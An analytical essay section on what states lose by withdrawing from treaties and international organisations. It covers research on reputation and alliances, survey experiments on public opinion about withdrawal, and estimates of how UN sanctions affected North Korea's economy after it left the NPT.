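The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas study withdrawals from international organisations, which have a founding treaty, a permanent secretariat and regular meetings. In *Exiting an international organization*, a 2026 explainer for the political science website Good Authority, they count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, by 127 countries from 90 organisations. Their definition excludes treaties with no headquarters, such as New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026. Their findings therefore apply to arms control only by analogy.

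*The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) reports broader results on reputation than Schmidt does. Withdrawal was associated with lower investor confidence and with worse political-risk ratings, which investors use to judge how safe a country is. States that withdrew were also less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, and other states were less likely to sign treaties with them. The reputational damage varied with the earlier reputations of both the state and the organisation.

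Material losses were small on average. The two scholars tested for them in economic organisations, which make up more than half of all international organisations, and they give three reasons to expect little harm. States choose to leave organisations where they have little to lose, they can find substitutes for what they give up, and some gain from leaving. Because of the first reason, the average is a poor guide to what a state would lose by leaving an organisation it depended on.

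Earlier research supports the idea that other treaties can substitute for the one a state leaves. According to the literature review in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024), Peinhardt and Wellhausen found that states leaving investment treaties keep most of their legal protections because other treaties overlap. By contrast, Bakaki and Böhmelt found that a state leaving an economic organisation was less likely to conclude a bilateral trade agreement in the following year. Arms control offers fewer substitutes than investment law. When the INF Treaty ended, no other agreement limited Russia's ground-launched missiles in the range the treaty had covered.

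Some of the apparent penalty for leaving, including the worse ratings, may instead come from the conditions that led to the exit. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) report in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, a brief for the United Nations University, that states are more likely to withdraw when they are losing power or when their preferences have moved away from those of other members. Investors might mark down a declining state even if it had left nothing, and a state at odds with most of the world might struggle to win a Security Council seat in any case.

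The brief also shows that about half of all withdrawing states later rejoined the same organisation. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, under President Reagan, returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. In 2025 it announced a third departure, to take effect at the end of December 2026. A state that can rejoin limits its losses. The United States could not rejoin the ABM and INF treaties, which ended when it left, but the states that left the landmine ban could rejoin it.

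Past averages may also be a poor guide when a state leaves many organisations at once. In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies, six of which Good Authority classes as formal intergovernmental organisations. The country had previously left 18 such organisations, never more than two in a year. If Helfer is right that repeated exits damage a reputation far more than a single one, the harm from leaving six at once could be more than six times the harm from leaving one. The historical data include no comparable American case to test this.

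### Broken alliances

Research on military alliances bears more directly on security, but it covers broken promises rather than lawful exits. *The Costs of Reneging* (Gibler 2008) found that states that had honoured their alliances were more likely to find new partners, and that a state's record also affected its involvement in disputes. *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (Crescenzi, Kathman, Kleinberg and colleagues 2012) reached a similar conclusion about later alliances, using data from 1816 to 2000 and a model that allows the effect of a violation to fade with time.

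According to LeVeck and Narang (2017), in *How international reputation matters*, governments give less weight to violations in "harder times", when many states are defaulting on their alliances at once, because such violations do little to show which partners are unreliable. States that had broken an alliance in harder times were more likely to find new allies than states that had done so when few others did. If governments judge treaty exits in the same way, the five European states that left the landmine ban within months of one another, all citing the Russian threat, should have lost less than a state leaving alone in a quiet period.

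Unreliable states still find allies, but on different terms. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* (Narang and LeVeck, 2019) examined alliances between 1919 and 2001 and compared them to investments, which are safer when spread over many assets. It found that governments were more likely to bring unreliable states into alliances with several members, where others could make up for a default. Governments that signed two-party alliances with unreliable partners signed more such alliances with other states as insurance. The paper also cites research by Mattes, who found that partners of previously unreliable states wrote more precise agreements and built more joint military institutions into them.

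This affects the interpretation of Schmidt's figures. A government that distrusts a state after its exit might join just as many treaties with it but insist on tighter verification or a shorter term. A count of ratifications would then show no loss, even though the state would face worse terms in every later negotiation because it had left.

### Where the studies disagree

Schmidt finds that states outside the abandoned treaty do not react, whereas research on alliances and international organisations suggests that outsiders do. The studies measure different things, which may explain part of the difference. Breaking an alliance is a violation, which should alarm outsiders more than lawful withdrawal does. The leaving state's former partners also vote in the UN General Assembly, which elects the temporary members of the Security Council, so their votes alone could account for some of the lost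 seats.

Risk ratings are harder to reconcile with Schmidt's result because the firms that issue them are not party to any treaty. These firms may be more sensitive to a withdrawal than governments are, or they may be responding to the political trouble that led to it. Schmidt's evidence on lawful treaty exits is more direct because it compares members and non-members after the same event.

The studies also differ on whether the damage lasts under a new leader. According to *Previous commitments & future promises*, a paper on alliance reliability, Gibler found that leaders who had violated earlier agreements were less likely to form new alliances. Schmidt compared treaty exits that were followed by a change of leader within six years with those that were not, and found no substantive difference in the loss of cooperation. France is the exception. Alliances and the French case thus give some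 support to Brewster's argument that a reputation can recover under a new government, but the wider record of treaty exits gives little.

Researchers have also changed their view of whether one exit leads to others. Schmidt restricted the main analysis to first exits partly because earlier work by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas had found that one withdrawal tends to lead to more. Their 2026 brief concludes that most exits are isolated, although departures by powerful states make others more likely. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries had left by 2017.

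Schmidt found a smaller loss of cooperation across all 572 unilateral exits than across first exits alone. States that leave later may face less anger, or the remaining members may already have adjusted to the first departure. States may also leave together because they share a grievance, as whaling countries did after the International Whaling Commission changed its quotas. The five states that left the landmine ban also shared a reason, so the first notices may not have caused the later ones.

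## Survey experiments on how the public judges withdrawal

Statistical studies struggle to separate the effect of leaving a treaty from the effect of whatever drove the state to leave. Survey experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random which respondents read about an exit. Each respondent reads one version of a short text, and the versions often differ by a single sentence. Because the assignment is random, the groups have roughly the same mix of ages and party affiliations. If, say, 40 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other support a treaty, the extra sentence probably explains the 10-point difference.

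Most of these experiments measure how voters judge their own government's withdrawals, and few measure whether foreigners still trust the state that left. Most of the evidence on arms control comes from ordinary opinion polls, which record attitudes but don't show what caused them.

### Voters at home

In *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) ran four experiments on Americans between 2018 and 2020. In two of them, just before the 2020 election, about 1,800 people each compared four pairs of invented candidates for president in 2028. The candidates' sex, race, years in politics and position on whether to leave or remain in an "imperfect" international organisation varied at random. One version also gave each candidate's party.

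Supporting withdrawal raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by about 5 points among Republicans. It lowered that chance by 6 to 10 points among Democrats and by 4 to 5 among independents. Across all respondents, the effect was indistinguishable from zero when the profiles named a party and negative when they did not. By comparison, favouring a larger role for government in the economy raised a candidate's chance by about 8 points. A Republican seeking the party's nomination might therefore gain by promising to leave. However, in the profiles that named a party, the effect among Republicans shrank and lost statistical significance when the two scholars allowed for inattentive respondents.

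The other two experiments tested whether a justification makes leaving more popular. In 2018, 862 people read that the United States had tried to improve its trade position within an economic organisation but that its efforts had "come up short". Three groups also read a sentence in which analysts argued that the organisation had reduced national security, worsened the effects of globalisation or cost too much. A fourth group got no reason. The analysis covered only the 479 attentive respondents. Support for leaving was 12 per cent among those who got no reason and 25 per cent among those who got one. Each of the three reasons raised support by about the same amount.

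In the 2020 version, a candidate boasted of having pulled the country out of NATO, the World Trade Organization and the World Meteorological Organization. Some respondents also read that these organisations did not advance US national interests, which raised approval of the policy and willingness to vote for the candidate by about 6 per cent. Independents accounted for most of the change. Another group read that the organisations' headquarters needed to move. This deliberately dull reason worked less well on average, but the gap between the two reasons was statistically significant for only one of the four questions, so some of the benefit may come from giving any explanation at all.

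The statement of reasons that most arms control treaties require can therefore help a departing government win over its own voters. In an explainer for Good Authority, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that President Trump aimed his January 2026 withdrawals partly at voters who wanted action against "government waste".

Still, before the 2020 candidate experiments, 65 per cent of American respondents chose to remain in international organisations after reading that these are useful but sometimes fall short.

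### Whether supporters follow their leader

A leader's supporters may also change their minds once the leader decides to withdraw. *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (Good Authority, 2026) describes a test of this by Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate, using the Paris climate agreement. In early January 2025, before Trump's second inauguration, they showed Americans expert projections that the United States would probably leave the agreement, would probably stay, or might do either. People who read that it would probably leave supported the agreement less, and the effect was strongest among Republicans.

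The two scholars surveyed some of the same people again after Trump announced the exit on 20 January. Republican support for the agreement was 9.3 points lower than before. This second result is weaker evidence because everyone had lived through the same events, which left no comparison group. Beliefs about climate change itself barely changed in the American experiment.

The public does not always go along with a government's decision to withdraw. Friedhoff and Goldsmith reported in *Despite US Withdrawal from Paris Agreement, Majority Still Supports It* that most Americans still backed the agreement after Trump announced the first US exit in 2017.

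*Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* reports a similar pattern from a survey experiment with 1,219 Americans. Some of them read their government's criticisms of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the United States never joined. The criticisms raised opposition to the treaty's ban on possession, especially when they concerned security or the treaty's design, but had little effect on people's existing dislike of nuclear arms. Voters can thus accept the case against a treaty without giving up its goal, which leaves a later government room to negotiate a replacement.

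### Polls on arms control treaties

In early 2019, as the United States was leaving the INF Treaty, two polls differed considerably on Republican opinion. The Program for Public Consultation (2019), based at the University of Maryland, asked respondents to choose between starting the six-month withdrawal process, to be completed unless Russia made the changes Washington wanted, and staying in the treaty while redoubling efforts to settle both sides' concerns. Nationally, 66.4 per cent chose to stay and 30.0 per cent chose to start withdrawing. Among Republicans, 54.7 per cent chose to stay.

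Before answering, respondents read arguments for leaving the treaty and for staying in it. The case for leaving, as the Program for Public Consultation presented it, was that Russia had cheated for years and that the treaty kept American missiles out of Asia while China built its own freely. According to the Center for Public Integrity, 80 per cent of Republicans found this case compelling, and 58 per cent also found the case for staying compelling.

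The second poll, by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, found that 72 per cent of Republicans supported leaving, while 74 per cent of Democrats and 56 per cent of independents opposed it. Smeltz, in *Scholars vs the Public*, attributes the Republican figure to support for a Republican president, because 90 per cent of Republicans also wanted the United States and Russia to agree on limits to nuclear weapons. That is plausible, but a voter could want such limits and still think that Russian cheating had made this treaty worthless. Part of the gap between the polls probably arose because the Maryland question gave people a specific alternative to leaving.

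Support for arms control in general is broad. CISSM (2019), the University of Maryland's centre for security studies, reported that more than eight in ten Americans wanted to continue having arms control treaties with Russia. Nukewatch's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits* (2026) gives the results of a YouGov poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken shortly before New START expired. Of the Trump voters polled, 85 per cent wanted him to accept Russia's offer to keep to the treaty's limits for at least another year. One of the two organisations that commissioned the poll, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, works to reduce nuclear dangers.

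This support may not translate into votes against a president who leaves a treaty if few voters have heard of it. In December 2010, shortly before the Senate voted on New START, a Pew survey found that most Americans favoured the treaty, but 83 per cent had heard little or nothing about it.

### Legal commitments and the president's party

Michael Tomz, a political scientist at Stanford, has studied whether a legal commitment changes which policies people will accept. In such experiments, everyone reads about the same policy, and some also learn that it would violate an agreement. American studies have typically found that arguments from international law move opinion towards compliance by 4 to 20 percentage points, while results from other countries are more mixed. *International commitments and domestic opinion* (Tingley and Tomz, 2019) used survey experiments to study how the Paris Agreement,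 whose pledges are voluntary, affects American support for costly climate policies. Earlier work by the same pair, cited in *Public Preferences for International Law*, found that Americans were more willing to support trade sanctions against countries that violate environmental law.

These experiments concern breach, so they bear only indirectly on lawful exit. Once a state has left a treaty, its critics at home can no longer say that a new missile would violate it. If that argument shifts public support by even a few points, a government has a domestic reason to withdraw openly instead of cheating. Open exit also avoids the treaty's own sanctions, as Helfer points out.

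A president's party also affects how easily the country can join or replace a treaty. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, leave voters aside and model the bargaining between the president and the Senate. Each politician's satisfaction with a given level of military spending is

**(1 − m) + h × m/(m + f)**

where m is the share of national resources that the politician's own country spends on its forces, f is the share the rival spends, and h measures how hawkish the politician is. The first part is what remains for other uses. The second is the country's share of some international prize, which a hawk values more.

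A very dovish politician (one with a very low h) would cut spending even if the rival kept all its weapons. Senators know this, so when a dovish president proposes a treaty, they cannot tell whether the rival will comply. A hawkish senator with access to secret information can reassure them by endorsing the deal, and the president can win that endorsement by agreeing to military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. Nixon and George W. Bush had no trouble getting their arms treaties with Moscow ratified, while Obama had to agree to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal to get New START through.

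The model does not cover withdrawal, but it suggests a consequence of leaving that opinion polls miss. A new treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so a Democratic president who wants to replace an abandoned one may have to make concessions a second time to get it ratified. By the same logic, other politicians learn little about the rival from a hawk's decision to leave, because hawks value arms limits less to begin with. A dove's decision to leave would be much stronger evidence that the rival had cheated.

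### Foreign publics

Arias and Bassan-Nygate also ran an experiment in Argentina. Some people read that Argentina might leave the Paris Agreement, some read about the American exit, and the rest read only background information. Reading that Argentina might leave reduced support for the agreement and for international law. Reading about the American exit slightly reduced concern about climate change but had no meaningful effect on support for the agreement or for other international institutions.

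This is good evidence that Argentines did not follow the American example, but weak evidence about American reputation. An Argentine could value the Paris Agreement as highly as before and still conclude that the United States was unreliable. The same limitation applies to Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer's *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, which surveyed 3,000 people in China and 3,007 in the United States and found that other countries' failures to cut emissions were unlikely to weaken support for the agreement.

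Experiments that measure trust in the United States have mostly tested the effect of its domestic politics. In *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy*, Myrick (2022) surveyed 2,000 British adults and prompted some of them to think about the hostility between the American parties. Those who were prompted rated Britain's relationship with the United States lower than the others did. They did not expect the United States to break its existing security commitments, but the prompt did more harm to their view of its long-term reputation. In an account of the same project, which included 150 members of the British Parliament, Myrick writes that polarisation makes other countries less willing to enter future partnerships with the United States.

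Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025), in *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?*, surveyed people in Australia, India, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States about American nuclear protection. They found little evidence that the party in power affected confidence in that protection, but signs of political division reduced it. Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data* (2026), which summarises the published article, adds that the damage from public polarisation can persist after power changes hands. Brewster argued that a country's reputation recovers slowly if foreigners blame its political system, and these results suggest that many do. The experiments did not test the effect of leaving a treaty.

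The closest evidence on exit comes from Iran, after the United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018. Researchers pooled 15 polls from 2014 to 2024 and found that the share of Iranians with a favourable view of the United States fell from 26.5 per cent before the exit to 14.3 per cent afterwards, according to a summary by CISSM. When the Biden administration was considering a return, only 37 per cent of Iranians thought it likely to keep its obligations fully, according to The Iran Primer, a website on Iranian affairs.

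The exit does not explain all of this distrust. The United States also reimposed heavy sanctions, which would have made it unpopular in any case. The magazine The American Conservative quotes a poll taken after the exit in which 72 per cent of Iranians said the deal showed that concessions were not worthwhile, because other powers would not keep their side. That was only five points higher than in January 2018, four months before the United States left.

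### From opinion to government behaviour

Researchers tell every respondent in a survey experiment about a withdrawal, but most people hear little about arms treaties. The effects they measure are therefore closer to what would happen if the whole country paid attention. They also usually record answers within minutes, and opinions formed that quickly may fade before an election or a negotiation.

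A larger problem is that survey respondents do not ratify treaties. Governments have intelligence reports and long experience of one another, so they may keep cooperating with a state their voters distrust, or stop cooperating with one their voters still like. Schmidt's count of treaties joined after an exit measures what governments did, and surveys cannot. Surveys of legislators come closer, but most legislators do not negotiate treaties and are not bound by their answers.

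Public opinion can still influence governments indirectly. Webley-Brown and Sukin cite Goldsmith and Horiuchi's research on 58 countries, which found that foreign opinion of the United States shapes policy. Distrust probably matters most when a government needs public consent for a specific step, such as accepting foreign missiles on its soil or giving up part of a nuclear programme in return for a promise.

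## North Korea after the Non-Proliferation Treaty: measuring the sanctions

North Korea is the only state that has left the NPT, and the UN Security Council has since banned most of its exports. Economists have estimated how much the bans reduced its output and income. These estimates don't show whether leaving the treaty caused the loss, because the heaviest sanctions came thirteen years after North Korea left.

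### From the first notice to the second

North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the treaty. In Resolution 825 of 11 May, the Security Council called on it to reconsider but imposed no penalty. China and Pakistan abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, after direct talks with the United States.

Further talks produced the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994. North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium-producing reactors and stay in the NPT. In return, the United States promised to arrange two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making weapons material, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished. North Korea therefore gained from its first attempt to leave the treaty.

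In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. North Korea denied having admitted this. On 14 November the international consortium that supplied North Korea with oil decided to stop deliveries from December. On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart its reactors, and by the end of the month it had expelled the inspectors. It declared its withdrawal from the treaty on 10 January 2003.

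The oil cut-off came eight weeks before North Korea left the treaty, so it cannot have been a penalty for leaving. The loss of the light-water reactors is harder to classify. The consortium suspended their construction in December 2003 and cancelled the project in 2006, both after the exit, but by then the United States already regarded the uranium programme as a breach of the 1994 deal.

Governments and lawyers have never agreed on when North Korea left the treaty, or whether it did. North Korea says its membership ended on 11 January 2003. If its 1993 withdrawal notice had lapsed, the January statement could count only as a new notice, and the three-month notice period would have ended on 10 April. A third view is that North Korea never validly left, because the events it cited did not meet the test in Article X. On that view, each of its nuclear tests has violated the treaty. The other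 members avoided ruling on the question. At their 2003 meeting, the chairman held North Korea's nameplate so that they did not have to decide whether to display it.

The Security Council did not settle the matter either. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to it on 12 February 2003, with Russia and Cuba abstaining. The Council met on 9 April, the day before the longer notice period would have run out. Its members expressed concern but took no further action because China opposed even a formal condemnation.

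### Sanctions after the tests

North Korea faced no UN sanctions for three years after it announced its withdrawal from the treaty. In July 2006 it launched seven missiles, and the Security Council responded with Resolution 1695, which required states to keep missile goods and funding from reaching it. North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October, and five days later the Council banned trade with it in heavy weapons and luxury goods under Resolution 1718.

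In the same resolution, the Council demanded that North Korea "immediately retract" its withdrawal and ordered it to meet the obligations of NPT members. After that, the legal dispute mattered much less, because the UN Charter bound North Korea to the same duties whether or not it had left. At most, its exit had freed it from those duties for less than four years.

| North Korean action | Council's response | Main measures |
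|---|---|---|
| Missile launches, July 2006 | Resolution 1695, 15 July 2006 | Ban on supplying missile goods |
| First nuclear test, 9 October 2006 | Resolution 1718, 14 October 2006 | Bans on heavy weapons and luxury goods; asset freeze |
| Second nuclear test, 25 May 2009 | Resolution 1874, 12 June 2009 | Wider arms ban; cargo inspections |
| Rocket launch, December 2012; third nuclear test, 12 February 2013 | Resolutions 2087, 22 January 2013, and 2094, 7 March 2013 | Tighter financial restrictions |
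| Fourth nuclear test, 6 January 2016 | Resolution 2270, 2 March 2016 | First limits on coal and iron exports |
| Fifth nuclear test, 9 September 2016 | Resolution 2321, 30 November 2016 | Cap on coal exports |
| Long-range missile tests, July 2017 | Resolution 2371, 5 August 2017 | Ban on coal, iron and seafood exports |
| Sixth nuclear test, 3 September 2017 | Resolution 2375, 11 September 2017 | Ban on textile exports; limits on fuel imports |
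| Long-range missile test, 29 November 2017 | Resolution 2397, 22 December 2017 | Ban on machinery imports; return of overseas workers by the end of 2019 |

Until 2016 the Council's sanctions mainly targeted the weapons programmes and the finances of the elite, and North Korea found other sources of money. The later resolutions threatened the whole economy. *The Economic Costs of Trade Sanctions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports that they prohibited 88 per cent of the country's previous exports. Recorded exports fell from $1.77 billion in 2017 to $243 million in 2018. These figures come from KOTRA, South Korea's trade promotion agency, as reported in a Chinese-language Sputnik article, *朝鲜去年对华贸易占比高达98.2%* (2026).

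### Estimating the loss from firms, lights and prices

A fall in exports does not show how much poorer a country has become, and North Korea has published no regular national accounts since the 1960s. Kim and colleagues therefore estimated the loss from indirect evidence.

They first worked out how heavily the bans should have hit each of 174 counties. South Korean researchers had listed 2,960 companies that two North Korean state newspapers named between 2000 and 2019. Kim and colleagues used the manufacturers and power plants on the list to estimate each county's mix of industries, giving more weight to companies that the papers mentioned more often. For each industry they calculated the share of its 2011–2015 exports that the UN later banned. The share was nearly 100 per cent for textiles and zero for leather. A county's exposure is the weighted average:

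**exposure = sum over industries of (industry's weight in the county × banned share of its exports)**

With invented weights, a county with 60 per cent textiles and 40 per cent leather would have an exposure of about 0.6. The actual average was 0.55.

Between 2013 and 2019, counties with 10 percentage points more exposure to the export bans lost about 2.9 per cent more night-time light, as measured by satellite. The more exposed counties had not been dimming faster between 2013 and 2015, which supports the view that the bans caused the difference.

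Kim and colleagues estimated output from light using Chinese counties that have output figures and are similar to North Korean counties in brightness and population density. In those Chinese counties, a 10 per cent change in light went with a change in output of about 4.2 per cent. A North Korean county at the 75th percentile of exposure (0.73) would therefore have lost about 4.1 per cent more manufacturing output than one at the 25th percentile (0.39).

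The UN import bans raised the prices of the banned goods in North Korea by about 38 per cent. This estimate uses local market prices that a South Korean company pays contacts in North Korea to record, covering about 70 products in six cities from 2013 to 2019. The rise appeared smaller in Pyongyang, the capital, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Comparisons between counties miss damage that spreads across the whole country, such as when a textile town that loses its foreign customers buys less from everywhere else. Kim and colleagues therefore built a model in which counties trade with one another and with the outside world while workers stay where they are. Export bans reduce foreign demand. Import bans remove a share s of foreign goods and multiply the average price of the foreign supply by

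**(1 − s)^(1/(1 − θ))**

where θ measures how easily buyers can replace one foreign product with another. Kim and colleagues set θ at 6, which best matched the observed prices. A ban on half of an industry's foreign goods then raises the price of its foreign supply by 15 per cent, and a ban on nine-tenths raises it by 58 per cent.

The model also gives estimates for conditions that did not occur:

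| Scenario | Manufacturing output | Real income |
|---|---|---|
| Export bans only | −6.4% | −7.7% |
| Export and import bans, as imposed | −12.9% | −15.3% |
| The same bans, with the trade deficit held at its earlier level | −18.6% | −21.5% |
| The same bans, with no trade deficit | −22.0% | −24.4% |
| No foreign trade at all | −43.7% | −55.9% |

The bans did less damage than they could have because North Korea kept importing far more than it exported. It must have financed that deficit through credit, aid or illegal earnings. If the money had run out, the loss of output would have been about 70 per cent larger.

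The figures of 12.9 and 15.3 per cent cover only manufacturing and electricity, leaving out farming, services and coal mining, although coal had been one of the country's main exports. The estimate for the import bans is less certain than that for the export bans. Counties that relied on imported parts had been growing brighter before 2016, probably because the government favoured heavy industry. They dimmed significantly if the comparison starts in 2014 but not in 2013. When Kim and colleagues assumed that the government subsidised the inputs that the bans had made scarce, the loss of output shrank to 9.6 per cent, but real income fell by 16.5 per cent because households paid for the subsidies.

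The model's predictions for individual counties were poor. For each 1 per cent fall it predicted in a county's output, the fall inferred from light was only about 0.2 per cent. Kim and colleagues concede that the model may be wrong, though errors in the data would also weaken the match. The model's national total looks more plausible. South Korea's central bank, the Bank of Korea, estimated that North Korean manufacturing shrank by 16.3 per cent between 2017 and 2019, which includes any decline from other causes.

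### Where the losses fell

Earlier sanctions had shifted economic activity towards Pyongyang, manufacturing cities and trading towns near China. Lee (2018), in *International isolation and regional inequality*, found that these places became brighter at night relative to the rest of the country when sanctions increased. Lee attributes the shift to the government protecting its elite, trade moving towards China, which was not enforcing the sanctions, and factories making goods to replace imports. Production also moved away from goods that need a lot of machinery, which could hold back industry in the long run.

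*Efficacy of Economic Sanctions against North Korea*, a later study published by the Korea Institute for International Economic Policy, covers eight UN resolutions from 2012 to 2019. In its estimates, the gap in light between Pyongyang and the rest of the country widens by about 0.4 per cent with each additional sanction. Manufacturing cities, mining areas and the Chinese border region again became relatively brighter, but the areas around nuclear facilities did not, possibly because the government moved electricity elsewhere.

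Son and Cho (2021), in *Are Economic Sanctions against North Korea Effective?*, reached a different result for mining. In the 25 cities they tracked from 1992 to 2019, growth in night-time light slowed from 2016, most of all in coal-mining cities and in inland cities with little industry. It slowed only slightly in Pyongyang and the border cities. Moon, in *Dark North Korea*, cites the researcher Kim Daul's estimate that light fell by about 5.4 per cent a year after 2017, except in areas with active trade. If light and output are related as they are in China, output would have fallen by a little over 2 per cent a year.

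The studies disagree about industrial and mining areas partly because they measure sanctions differently. Counting resolutions gives the 2013 financial restrictions and the 2017 coal ban equal weight. Kim and colleagues counted the products the UN banned, so they could detect damage to the places that made them. Lee's study also largely covers years when China still bought North Korean goods freely, so a factory town could do well under sanctions that would have hurt it in 2018.

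They agree more closely that the capital and the border suffered least. This matters for judging sanctions as a penalty because the people who decided to leave the NPT and test weapons live in Pyongyang. In an interview reported in North Korea Tech's *North Korea’s lights tell story of economic redistribution*, Lee argued that sanctions would probably fail as long as the government could suppress discontent over rising inequality.

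### What night light can measure

The satellites used in the recent studies pass over North Korea at about 1:30 in the morning. They detect light from factories that run night shifts, and defectors have told Kim and colleagues that some factories do. They mostly miss farms and daytime markets. The government switches off street lights before midnight everywhere except Pyongyang, so some of the capital's extra brightness may come from street lighting rather than higher income. Kim and colleagues reran their analysis without Pyongyang, and the export bans still had a significant effect.

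The government also decides who gets electricity, so a town can go dark because officials sent its power elsewhere, even if its people earn as much as before. Across countries, night-time light explains 44 per cent of the variation in GDP per person, according to an Economist article reproduced in the Nomis Foundation's *World Data Lab results published in The Economist*. Light is therefore a useful but rough guide where official figures are missing.

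38 North's *A New Look at North Korea’s Economic Redistribution During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2026) used night-time satellite images with pixels about 750 metres wide, which are fine enough to compare districts but not neighbouring buildings. Bright cities in other countries often overload the sensors, but North Korea is so dark that none of its lights did in Lee's 19 years of data.

Researchers also have to infer the cause of any change in night-time light. That became much harder after January 2020, when North Korea closed its borders against Covid-19 and cut its own trade more severely than UN sanctions had. Most estimates of the damage from sanctions therefore stop in 2019.

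### China, Russia and the weakening of the sanctions

North Korea's recorded exports reached $469 million in 2025, an eight-year high but only about a quarter of the 2017 figure. China accounted for 98.2 per cent of its trade that year, according to KOTRA, which gives China more influence over the cost of the sanctions than any other country has. Trade between the two is growing. AsiaOne's *Busy bridge traffic shows importance of Chinese trade to North Korea* (2026), citing Chinese customs data, reports that it reached $2.53 billion in the first ten months of 2026 and should pass the 2019 total of $2.79 billion by the end of the year.

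Those data omit smuggled goods and money that North Koreans earn abroad. Resolution 2397 required all countries to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 were still working in at least 17 countries, most of them in China. It estimates that they earned the government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. Even the lower earnings estimate nearly equals the country's recorded exports and would cover about a fifth of its $2.19 billion trade deficit, which softened the losses in Kim and colleagues' model.

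Eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) in October 2024 to replace a UN panel of experts that had investigated violations for about fifteen years. Russia had vetoed the panel's renewal on 28 March 2024, while China abstained, and the panel's mandate ended a month later. The sanctions remain in force because Russia cannot lift them without the agreement of the Security Council's other permanent members. But no UN body now documents violations in the same way, and MSMT can only publish its findings and press governments to act. A Seoul-based human rights group says that exports of banned coal and minerals have rebounded without UN oversight, carried by shipping networks that run through China and Russia (AsiaOne, *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses*, 2026).

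Russia had voted for every sanctions resolution, but its interests changed with the war in Ukraine because it needed shells and soldiers. In June 2024 Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin signed a partnership treaty, and North Korea later sent about 15,000 combat troops. In return, North Korea has received money, food and energy, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *North Korea growth topped 3 pct for third straight year in 2025*.

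The Bank of Korea estimates that North Korea's economy grew by 3.1 per cent in 2023, 3.7 per cent in 2024 and 3.5 per cent in 2025. A bank official quoted in The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026) said that output had passed its 2017 level. The bank relies on intelligence and trade data, and KEI's *What to Make of North Korea’s Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016* notes that some specialists consider its figures too optimistic. Even if the figures are accurate, the economy took eight years to regain its 2017 size and is probably still smaller than it would have been without sanctions.

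In October 2026 eleven countries and the European Union called for continued enforcement of sanctions on North Korea, which replied that sanctions would not change its position as a nuclear-armed state (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026). About a month later Kim Jong-un began a state visit to China, the first by a North Korean leader since 1982. Neither government's account of the talks mentioned nuclear weapons (Seiler, *Kim Jong-un’s State Visit*, 2026).

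The sanctions still harm North Korea. Joung Eun-lee, a researcher at a South Korean state institute, told Reuters that large joint projects with China, including tourism, would remain difficult without sanctions relief. North Korea's currency has also weakened sharply. The government has found ways to pay for imports, but it earns much of the money by sending soldiers to a war and taking 80 to 90 per cent of its overseas workers' wages.

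### How much of the loss came from leaving

Every UN sanctions resolution against North Korea followed a launch or a nuclear test, so the UN imposed no direct penalty for leaving the treaty. Leaving may still have led to the sanctions indirectly, if it led to the tests.

Suppose that p is the probability that North Korea, had it stayed in the NPT, would have tested weapons and drawn the same sanctions anyway. The expected loss that leaving added is then

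**(1 − p) × 15.3 per cent of real income**

If there was a 50% chance that North Korea would have faced the same sanctions without leaving the treaty, its exit would account for 7.7 percentage points of the estimated loss. If the chance was 80%, the exit would account for 3.1 points. Nobody can measure this chance, but several facts suggest that it was high. While still a member, North Korea broke with the inspectors and gained access to about 8,000 spent fuel rods containing plutonium. If the American account of the uranium programme is right, it was also secretly pursuing a second route to a bomb. The Security Council later sanctioned Iran while Iran was still a member, which shows that a state could be sanctioned without leaving.

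One can argue for a lower figure, because leaving the NPT closed off a settlement only for a time. As a member, North Korea would have had to readmit inspectors or remain in open breach, and pressure from other governments might have brought another bargain like that of 1994. But in September 2005, after it had left, North Korea promised in talks with five other countries to abandon its weapons and rejoin the treaty. It tested a nuclear device a year later, and the Council's demand in 2006 that it return shows that other governments had still not given up on a settlement.

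Most of the damage is probably attributable to the weapons programme, and only a small part to leaving the treaty. The delay made that small part an even weaker deterrent. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, a loss that begins thirteen years later counts about a quarter as much as an immediate one. Kim Jong-il, who took North Korea out of the treaty, died in December 2011, more than four years before the Security Council first restricted the country's coal exports.

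## Weapons built after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

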